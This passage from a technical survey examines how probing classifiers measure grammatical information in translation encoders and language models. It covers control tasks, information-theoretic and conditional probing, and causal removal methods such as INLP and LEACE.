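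For the larger of Wang and colleagues' two models, the best probe explained 82% of the variation for pairs and 76% for triples. But a probe can get much of this right from the last token alone. When they removed what shorter sequences predict, the figures fell to 63% and 18%. A split without overlap between training and test data therefore stops a probe from memorising, but it doesn't stop it from using a simpler cue. For POS tags, their training and test data still share word types, and they rely on selectivity instead.

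### Applying the tests to the translation results

The table lists the probes in the main translation studies and the check in each that does most to limit or reveal memorising.

| Study | Probe | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | linear | autoencoders |
| Belinkov and colleagues, morphology study | one hidden layer | autoencoders |
| Belinkov and colleagues, layer study | one hidden layer, dropout | most-frequent-tag baseline |
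| Blevins and colleagues | one hidden layer | most-frequent-label baseline |
| Zhang and Bowman | one hidden layer | untrained encoder, less probe data |
| Bisazza and Tump | linear | random feature, new words in the test |
| Belinkov and colleagues, 2019 article | linear | most-frequent-tag baseline |
| *Measuring Memorization Effect* | linear and one hidden layer | seen and unseen words |

The studies from 2016 to 2018 predate Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, and the last listed revision of the 2019 article came two months before the tasks were published. The closest equivalent is Bisazza and Tump's random feature, which they tested with both a linear and a larger probe. The morphology study compared the two kinds of probe on real labels and found similar rankings, but this comparison doesn't measure how much either probe memorised.

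A probe that memorised one tag for each word type would score about the same as the most-frequent-tag baseline, so the early POS results are the most open to the objection that their accuracy comes from the probe. Shi and colleagues didn't use that baseline, and in the layer study the left-to-right encoder only tied with it. The layer study's probe also had 500 hidden units and dropout, much like the least selective probes on ELMo.

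The results for higher phrases are stronger evidence that the accuracy belongs to the states. On grandparent labels, the translation encoder of Blevins and colleagues beat the lookup table by almost 24 points, and a probe can't produce such a lead by memorising a label for each word.

The lead could still come partly from memorising combinations of words, as the high POS accuracy of untrained encoders probably does. Blevins and colleagues did not test an untrained encoder, but Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the embeddings. Accuracy on POS tags was 91.3% at layer 0, 95.7% with random weights and 97.8% with trained weights. Accuracy on the type of a given phrase was 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%. The random weights thus provided about two thirds of the gain over layer 0 for POS tags but only a sixth for phrase types.

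Code lengths are less clear on this point. For phrases, ELMo with random weights gave 12% of the trained model's saving under the online code, but about half under the code that includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Both codes are still clearly shorter with the trained states. ELMo isn't a translation model, and its probe was given the boundaries of each phrase, so the proportions may differ for grandparent labels in a translation encoder.

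A control task could test this directly by assigning random labels to pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. Control labels don't have to depend on word type. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, assigns random labels by a state's position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes might exploit position. For grandparent labels, a pair-based control would show how much a probe can gain by memorising local word combinations, and a test set of new pairs would show whether the probe stays accurate when it can't use memorised pairs.

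## What does the gap over word embeddings measure?

In the layer study by Belinkov and colleagues, a probe on encoder states tagged about five percentage points more words correctly than a probe on skip-gram embeddings. According to the argument by Pimentel and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, if the probes were perfect, this gap would measure a property of English rather than grammar that the encoder added. The full argument uses two ideas from information theory.

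### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose "walk" is a noun in 40% of its occurrences and a verb in the other 60%. Before anyone looks at the sentence, the entropy of its tag is

$$H(T) = -0.4 \log_2 0.4 - 0.6 \log_2 0.6 \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

An even split would give exactly 1 bit, and a word with only one possible tag gives 0.

An embedding of "walk" is the same in every sentence, so it leaves the 0.97 bits untouched. The context can remove nearly all of them. If the other words make the right tag 99% certain every time, only 0.08 bits remain. The reduction of 0.89 bits is the mutual information between the tag and the context. In general, for a tag $T$ and a state $R$,

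$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the state is known.

Most words are much less ambiguous than "walk". If one word in ten were like it and the rest had a single tag each, context would supply only 0.09 bits per word.

### A state can't tell more than its sentence

An encoder computes the state $R$ from the sentence $S$ alone, so $R$ cannot contain more information about the tag $T$ than $S$ does. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.

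If no two words in context ever get the same state, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, the state can't contain less than the sentence either. The state also determines the word type $W$, which in turn determines the word's embedding $e(W)$. Together these steps give

$$I(T;S) = I(T;R) \ge I(T;W) \ge I(T;e(W))$$

They define the gain of the state over the embedding as

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;e(W)) = H(T \mid e(W)) - H(T \mid R)$$

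The embedding serves here as a type-level control, a version of the state that keeps only what depends on the word type. If every word has its own embedding, the gain equals $I(T;S \mid W)$, the information the sentence gives about the tag once the word is known. For "walk", that is the 0.89 bits from above. This expression does not include the encoder, so every encoder would have the same gain.

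The assumption seems to hold for many modern networks. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that Transformer language models turn different inputs into different sequences of states, both at initialisation and after training. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm rebuilds the exact input text from the states.

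The older translation encoders break the assumption, in part because a left-to-right state can contain at most the information in the words read so far. A bidirectional encoder's higher accuracy may therefore reflect information that the left-to-right states lack.

The other exception comes from vocabulary. A word-based translator gives all unknown words the same vector, so two sentences that differ only in an unfamiliar company name get identical states, and no probe can tell them apart. The state may then contain less information about the tag than the word does, in which case the step $I(T;R) \ge I(T;W)$ fails.

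### BERT against fastText

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because the true probabilities are unknown. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty with the cross-entropy of a probe on test data. On average this estimate is too high, and the error grows as the probe's probabilities get further from the true ones. To keep the error small, they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on held-out data.

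They applied the method to multilingual BERT in eleven languages. The table shows five of these languages, with all uncertainties in bits per word. A one-hot vector identifies only the word.

| Language | Labelled training words | Entropy of the tags | Left after one-hot | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 204,000 | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
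| Korean | 296,000 | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Czech | 1,173,000 | 3.33 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Finnish | 163,000 | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 38,000 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, which is one reason Pimentel and colleagues consider POS tagging a poor test. They report the English gain as 4.4% of the tags' entropy. This understates the gain, because context can't remove uncertainty that the word has already removed. BERT removes 41% of the 0.39 bits of uncertainty that fastText leaves in English.

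For the type of link between a word and the word it depends on, BERT had a positive gain in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English. Context can contribute more here, as it can for the labels of higher phrases.

The negative gains come from probe error, since the inequality rules out a negative gain in information. The Turkish row shows probe error even more clearly. A word's identity determines its fastText vector, so the one-hot vector can't contain less information about the tag. Yet the probe on one-hot vectors leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, while the probe on fastText leaves only 0.23. Presumably many of the Turkish test words never occur among the 38,000 training words. A one-hot vector gives the probe no useful information about a new word, whereas fastText can still use the word's ending.

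So the estimates measure what Pimentel and colleagues call ease of extraction, not mutual information. Ease of extraction is worth measuring, but they say it needs a proper definition.

### Usable information

A definition had appeared two months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a fixed set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in the set can reach:

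$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right]$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct tag after receiving the state. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best predictor in the set that receives no state:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

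If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It determines the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with the topic, for example. But a reader who can't break the code learns the topic only after somebody decrypts it.

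The same thing can happen between two layers of an encoder. Suppose a layer represents the part of speech of "walk" with two digits that match for a noun (00 or 11) and differ for a verb (01 or 10), with both versions of each equally common. Together the digits determine the tag, but neither digit alone helps predict it, since "walk" is a noun 40% of the time whether the digit is 0 or 1. A linear probe can only add up a contribution from each digit, so it can do no better than predict a 40% chance of a noun every time. The layer therefore has no usable information about the tag for a linear probe.

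If the next layer adds a third digit that is 1 when the first two differ, the mutual information is still 0.97 bits, because the third digit is determined by the first two. But a linear probe can now predict the tag from that digit, so the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 to 0.97 bits. A probe with a hidden layer could already compute the third digit from the first two, so the layer adds no usable information for such probes.

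This definition answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection to comparing encoders. Training on translation can't put more information about English grammar into a state than the sentence contained, but it can make more of it usable by a given kind of probe. A trained encoder differs from an untrained one in the same way. Every figure is relative to the chosen family of probes, so the family is part of the claim. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe the family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still relies on the definition and notes that a vector that encodes a label in a very nonlinear way can have high total but low usable information.

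The formula leaves out one part of ease, because it uses the best predictor in the family regardless of how many labelled words it takes to find it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead measures how much information a learner can get from a state after a limited number of examples. This amount is zero with no examples and approaches the usable information for the learner's family of predictors as the number of examples grows without limit. In between, it can be negative. When labels were very scarce, probes on BERT's long vectors fitted accidents of the training data and did worse than a guess based only on tag frequency.

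### Giving the probe both vectors

The usual gap comes from two separate probes, one on the state and one on the embedding $B$:

$$\text{score}(R) - \text{score}(B)$$

Hewitt and colleagues point out that subtracting the embedding's score from the state's penalises the state for any information it has lost. In the extreme case, a state could encode a part of speech only where the word alone doesn't determine it. Since most words are unambiguous, the state would score far below the embedding, and the gap would be negative even though the encoder had added information that the embedding lacks.

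Their alternative, conditional probing, gives one probe the embedding and the state together. The other probe gets the embedding, with zeros in place of the state:

$$\text{score}([B;R]) - \text{score}([B;0])$$

The state now only has to add what the embedding lacks. If the score is negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates conditional usable information, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B)$.

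In a test set of 100 words, 90 might have only one possible tag, while the other ten are "walk", used four times as a noun and six times as a verb. Each embedding identifies the word but not its context, so a probe trained on embeddings tags the 90 correctly and labels every "walk" a verb. A probe trained on the encoder's states might tag every "walk" correctly but mistag four of the other words because their states have become too similar to those of words with different tags. Both probes would then tag 96 words correctly.

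| Input to the probe | "Walk" correct (of 10) | Other words correct (of 90) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 6 | 90 | 96 |
| State | 10 | 86 | 96 |
| Embedding and state | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Plain subtraction gives a gap of zero. Conditional probing gives four points, which is everything that context could add in this text.

With perfect probes the two methods would agree, because a perfect probe could recover the word from the state and wouldn't need the embedding. They differ only when word identity is hard for the chosen type of probe to extract from the state. Apart from estimation error, the conditional gap should be at least as large as the other gap, since a probe given both vectors can ignore the embedding. The lead of almost 24 points over the lookup table that Blevins and colleagues found for grandparent labels could therefore grow, but should not shrink, if the probe also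 received the word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on ELMo, with linear probes and ELMo's own layer 0 as the embedding. The results are in bits.

| Label | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS, 17 tags | plain subtraction | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| POS, 17 tags | conditional | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| POS, fine-grained tags | plain subtraction | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
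| POS, fine-grained tags | conditional | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Type of dependency link | plain subtraction | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Type of dependency link | conditional | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

At least half of the part-of-speech information that layer 2 appears to lose is information the embedding already supplies. This confirms much of Hewitt and Liang's earlier suspicion that layer 1 does better because words are easier to identify there. In RoBERTa, too, the part-of-speech information that layer 0 lacks persists into much deeper layers than plain subtraction suggests. For named entities and sentiment, the choice of method did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

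However, the corrections are small. Plain subtraction leaves out 0.04 of the 0.20 bits that the state contributes in ELMo's second layer, and less in the first layer.

A linear probe on both the embedding and the encoder state adds the scores it computes from each. It therefore can't use a context clue that favours one tag for "walk" and a different tag for another word, unless the encoder has already combined the clue with the word.

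### Does this explain the ties with the lookup table?

In the layer study, probes on the states of left-to-right translators only tied with the most-frequent-tag baseline, and probes on Chang and Rafferty's states scored slightly below it. The toy case suggests that the states may contain plenty of useful context, but that probes lose as many points as they gain from it because the exact word has become hard to recover. This is an inference, since neither study gave a probe both the word and the state.

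This is probably not the main reason in the layer study, because layer 0 is already four points below the lookup table, before the encoder has blurred anything. The translator's limited vocabulary is still the more likely cause. Belinkov and colleagues mention that many names in their labelled text may be missing from that vocabulary, though they say so about semantic tags. Conditional probing with layer 0 wouldn't help with those words, because the probe would need a vector for the exact word in the treebank.

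When Zhang and Bowman gave the lookup table the same vocabulary as their networks, the two no longer tied. Even a left-to-right language model, whose states contain no information about later words, reached 94.7%, almost five points more than the table.

Loss of word identity is more plausible in Chang and Rafferty's study, which probed only the top layer. Evidence from other translation models is mixed. Ghader and Monz's neighbour counts suggest that an LSTM's top states lose much of the word's identity, while Voita and colleagues found that a Transformer's top states keep most of it. Neither measurement shows whether a small probe can identify the word from the state.

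Tenney and colleagues' test of CoVe comes close to conditional probing, because CoVe joins a word's GloVe embedding to its translation state. The gain of about eight points on POS tags is therefore what the state added to the embedding. But they did not report a score for the state alone, so we can't calculate how much plain subtraction understates what the state adds. We can't calculate this from the joined states in the 2019 article by Belinkov and colleagues either, because those states exclude layer 0.

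### What each comparison isolates

A gap also depends on how much room there is above the reference point. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg applied this to published probes of a network trained on the board game Othello. A linear probe had classified each square as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, but a predictor that used only who had placed each disc, ignoring all later flips, reached 80%. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99% against a floor of 81%, which is much better evidence that the network tracks flips.

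The result depends heavily on which baseline is used. In the layer study, the score of the network trained to tag, 95.55%, can serve as the ceiling. Layer 1 of the left-to-right translators scores 92.0%, which is 54% of the way from layer 0 to that ceiling but only about 1% of the way from the most-frequent-tag baseline. Both percentages may be too high, because a better tagger would raise the ceiling.

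The table sets out what the four comparisons can separate.

| Reference point for the state | What the gap reflects | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram embedding | training on translation and access to context, together | the effect of translation from the effect of context |
| Layer 0 | what the layers above the embeddings change | context gained from word identity lost, or learned processing from random mixing |
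| Most-frequent tag | whether the state does better than one fixed answer per word | use of context from differences in vocabulary, spelling and amount of labelled text |
| Layer 0, with the state added to it | what the state contributes beyond the word as the translator reads it | learned processing from random mixing |

Adding the state to layer 0 removes the penalty for lost word identity, but an untrained encoder would also show a positive gap. To measure what learning to translate contributes, one could run the joint probe on a trained encoder and on a copy with the same embeddings but random weights above them, then compare the two conditional gaps.

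## Does the translation model use the information a probe finds?

A decoder and a probe both receive the encoder's states, but each has its own weights, so they can use different parts of a state. Suppose one coordinate of every state is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs, and the decoder always multiplies that coordinate by zero. A probe can then tell nouns from verbs perfectly, but replacing the coordinate with random numbers wouldn't change any translation. A probe's accuracy can't show whether the decoder uses the information, because it is measured without the decoder.

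### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network drops information its task doesn't need. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000, so that tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs from the full data, where tense varies. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

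The table gives probe accuracies for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states into one sentence vector. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | GloVe start, property varies (%) | GloVe start, property constant (%) | Random start, property varies (%) | Random start, property constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

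Probing accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Memorising can't explain the accuracies, because the words that carry the property in the test sentences don't occur in the probe's training data. Much of the information evidently came from the networks' initial GloVe vectors, since accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 points when the embeddings started out random. Even then, accuracy stayed above chance, and by just as much when the property was useless for the task.

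A simpler experiment gave the same result. Researchers trained networks to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the "c" was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep it.

An encoder can store more information about a feature when the translation model needs it, as Bisazza and Tump found for gender in their French-Italian models. But the inference experiments show that we can't safely conclude a model needs a feature just because its encoder stores it.

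### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If networks relied on the syntax that probes find, those with higher probe scores might also handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 Transformer language models with up to eight billion weights. They measured how much of each sentence's dependency tree three kinds of probe could recover. They also checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs like "The walk tires us" and "The walk tire us", using 67 sets of 1,000 pairs.

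Across all the sets, no probe's score significantly predicted the models' accuracy. The structural probe did best but explained only about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models. The relation was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that even this is a coincidence, because a control probe that predicts distances between GloVe vectors also correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests.

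This fits Chang and Rafferty's translators, which had similar syntax scores but very different BLEU scores. But comparing models only indirectly tests whether they use syntax. Two models could rely on syntax equally but store it differently, so that a linear probe can extract it more easily from one than from the other. The result is a good reason not to rank models by probe scores, but a weaker reason to think that any one model ignores the syntax it encodes.

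Another approach measures how much of a state a property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual probe with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the state from features such as the word's embedding and its POS tag. The score is the share of the states' variation that the regression fails to explain. Refitting the regression without one group of features shows what that group adds to the rest.

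A probe can predict a label from a model's representations even when the label explains little of the variation in them. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to recognise speakers, ordinary probes identified speech sounds well above the baseline, but the sounds explained almost none of the variation. In BERT, syntactic features explained some variation that fastText embeddings did not, though less than the embeddings explained beyond the syntactic features. This is some evidence that BERT's syntax isn't just a by-product of word identity, but the syntactic features included the word's position and the sentence's length, which may account for part of the gain.

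Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational too. The share of variation doesn't measure use, because a network can depend heavily on a small part of its state. To find out what the network depends on, researchers have to change the state and observe the effect.

### Taking a label out of the states

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues remove a property from a network's states and measure the damage. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works like this for POS tags:

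1. Train a linear classifier to predict the tags from the states. Its weights pick out the directions in which the states of differently tagged words differ.
2. Project these directions out of every state. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new state is $h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the new states and remove its directions as well. Repeat until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the commonest tag.
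4. Pass the final states to the rest of the network, whose weights stay the same, and measure its performance on its own task.

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, then $h \cdot w = 4.8$ and the projection changes the state to $h - 4.8w = (-0.84, 1.12)$. Every projected state, including this one, has a dot product of zero with $w$, so the old classifier can no longer use that direction.

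One control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, because any large change might harm performance. A second gives the correct labels back as extra input and retrains the output layer. If performance recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the damage.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's final states, from which the model predicts each word. The input in this experiment includes the word, so BERT's accuracy is about 94% before they apply the method.

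| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | With labels given back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| POS, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| POS, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
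| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Removing information about the 12 coarse POS tags lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowers it by fewer than five, so word prediction seems to depend on part of speech. A probe finds phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, but removing that information doesn't lower word-prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end.

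Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and damage was close to zero (0.085). Six is a small sample, and the damage also depends on how many directions the method removes, so Elazar and colleagues don't rank the properties by importance. Even without the correlation, phrase boundaries show that a probe can easily predict a property that is dispensable at that layer.

When the researchers hid the words from BERT, removing POS information hurt BERT's predictions of function words most. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began to predict nouns and verbs instead of function words, such as "rotate" for "and". This makes sense, because knowing that a word is a determiner narrows the candidates to a few, far fewer than the thousands of possible nouns.

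Removing information does not always do the most damage at the layer where a probe finds it best. With the words visible, probes found the coarse tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing the tag information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. Part of the reason may be that later layers can recover information removed earlier. After a removal in any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

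### Collateral damage

Removing 585 of 768 directions leaves little of the state, and removing that many at random already does great harm. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with two methods that remove fewer directions. For each tag, mean projection removes the direction between the average state of words with that tag and the average state of all other words. LEACE also removes one direction per tag in this experiment, and is proven to leave no linear information about the tags.

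Before removal, a probe predicted the fine-grained POS tags with about 90% accuracy, and BERT predicted 94.1% of the words correctly.

| Method | Directions removed | Probe accuracy after removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | With tags given back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 92.2 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 16.7 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 96.8 |
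| LEACE | 45 | 16.3 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

In this replication, INLP needed even more directions than before, and removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the tags did. The original method therefore gave no evidence that BERT uses the fine-grained tags. The gentler methods did give evidence, since they reduced accuracy by 23 to 29 points while random removal barely reduced it. The finding therefore still holds despite the objection, but the effect is about a third of the roughly 80 points that INLP suggested. For the coarse tags, it is only four to seven points.

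The random control in this experiment matches only the number of directions deleted. A random direction may carry much less of the states' variation than the line between the average noun and the average verb, so deleting it may change the states less. A fairer control would also match the amount of variation removed.

### Redundant copies

Removal can also leave some of the information in place. Many researchers delete only the one direction their probe uses, and conclude from a small drop in performance that the network doesn't need the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that researchers can't conclude from either a small or a large drop whether the network needs the property unless they train a new probe on the altered states.

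Suppose a state contains the same label twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy gives $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can use the second copy and do as well as before. If the rest of the network also uses the second copy, translation performance doesn't change, although the network may need the label. If it uses the first, performance drops, although the state still contains the label. The experiment therefore tests whether the network relies on the first copy, not whether it needs the label.

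Jiang trained small networks to track the parity of a string of bits, the product of a series of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. After one direction was deleted, new probes nearly always recovered their original accuracy. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction removed less than 5% of the networks' accuracy. Deleting directions until new probes failed, or until 100 were gone, removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases. Random deletions of the same size removed under 4%.

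The exception was one training run on parity, in which the method removed all linear traces of the label from a layer and the network still solved the task. Either the network didn't depend on the label at that layer, or it had stored the label in a nonlinear form that no linear method would remove. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. INLP does remove redundant linear copies, because it trains a new classifier after every removal, but these repeated removals also make it so destructive.

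### Changing units in translation encoders

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied translation models with a two-layer LSTM encoder. They trained three models for each of five target languages and looked for units (single numbers in the top layer's states) that behaved alike in independently trained models. Setting the 50 most widely shared of the 500 units to zero lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while doing the same to the 50 least shared lowered it by only two or three.

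Many of the shared units tracked a word's position in the sentence, so the loss can't all be due to grammar. But in each translation model, the best single unit predicted with 64% to 79% accuracy whether a word began, continued or lay outside a noun phrase. In 12 of the 15 models, this unit was among the 50 most shared. The experiment erased all 50 together, so it doesn't show how much this unit contributed to the loss.

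A more specific test changed the grammar of the output. Bau and colleagues looked for encoder units that predicted the tense of the corresponding word in the translation. They changed the values of the best units for the chosen source word, ran the decoder, and checked whether the translated word had the new tense. They did the same for number and gender. These are the best success rates for English to Spanish:

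| Change | Units changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67 |
| Present to past | 1 | 49 |
| Number | 5 | 37 |
| Gender | 5 | 21 |

In "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", for example, the Spanish verb changed from *apoyó* ("supported") to *apoya* ("supports"). Modifying a single unit out of 500 was often enough to change the tense. At the best setting for tense, BLEU fell by about two points, so the translations stayed largely intact. These results are the most direct evidence that a decoder responds to grammatical information in the encoder's states.

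Setting the unit to zero was enough for the Spanish example, but the same change required a value of −20 in French and −50 in Chinese. An LSTM's output always lies between −1 and 1, so the decoder never receives such extreme values in normal use, and its response to them is weak evidence of what it normally relies on. The low rates for number and gender are also hard to interpret. The decoder might not rely on the encoder for them, but Bau and colleagues think it more likely that many units share the information.

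In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing whether the translation model uses POS information. They trained a linear probe on the 2,000 units of a two-layer bidirectional encoder and ranked the units by their weights in the probe. Setting the top units to zero in an English-French translator lowered BLEU more than zeroing the units least shared between networks, but less than zeroing the most shared ones. Zeroing units chosen for semantic tags lowered BLEU slightly more than zeroing those chosen for POS.

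The translator therefore depends to some extent on units that are useful for predicting POS. But those units can also carry other information, and erasing them doesn't erase all the information about tags. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a new probe on only the lowest-ranked 10% of units, it reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for all units. This is Jiang's problem of redundant copies in a translation encoder. However, giving each word its most frequent tag was 91.6% accurate in this study, so a probe could reach 80.6% from partial knowledge of the words alone. The result doesn't show whether the lowest-ranked units also encode the part of the tag that depends on context.

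### Removing information about idioms

Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, used INLP on Transformer translators from English into seven European languages to remove information about whether the translator would paraphrase an idiom or translate it word for word. Before this intervention, the translators paraphrased only 18% to 24% of figurative idioms.

Dankers and colleagues trained 50 classifiers to predict whether a translation model would paraphrase an idiom or translate it word for word. They then removed the directions these classifiers used from the idiom's states in the embeddings and the first four layers. On average, 27% to 40% of the paraphrases became word-for-word translations, depending on the language. In Italian, for example, the translation of "hand in hand" changed from *di pari passo* ("at an equal pace") to the literal *mano nella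 mano*.

As a control, Dankers and colleagues removed information about how common the idiom's words are. This worked almost as well, changing 27% to 34% of the paraphrases. The two removals had the same effect in German and Swedish and differed most in Spanish, by ten points. They conclude that idiomatic translations are brittle. Given the control, most of the effect also can't count as evidence that the translation model uses this particular property.

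### Has anyone removed POS or constituent labels from a translation encoder?

A non-exhaustive search found no study that removes POS tags or constituent labels from a translation encoder's states and measures the effect on translation quality. *Hard but Robust, Easy but Sensitive* (2019) reports a related experiment that leaves out source words of one part of speech at a time. Translation quality fell most without nouns or adjectives. But leaving out a noun removes its meaning along with its tag, so the experiment doesn't test whether the decoder uses the tag.

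Existing tools allow a proper test. One could use LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from the top layer, confirm that a new probe fails, run the decoder, and compare the loss in BLEU with the loss from removing random directions that carry equal variation. It would be hard to remove the tag without also removing information about the word's identity. Most words have only one possible tag, so the directions that distinguish nouns from verbs also help to identify the words. BLEU could fall just because the decoder confuses one word with another.

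Ambiguous words would give a clearer result. If the decoder relies on the part of speech in the state of "walk", erasing the difference between its noun and verb uses should produce more French translations with *promenade* in place of a form of *marcher*, or the reverse. If these errors did not increase, the result would be harder to interpret, because the decoder also receives the states of the neighbouring words and the French words it has already produced, and it might infer the part of speech from those instead.
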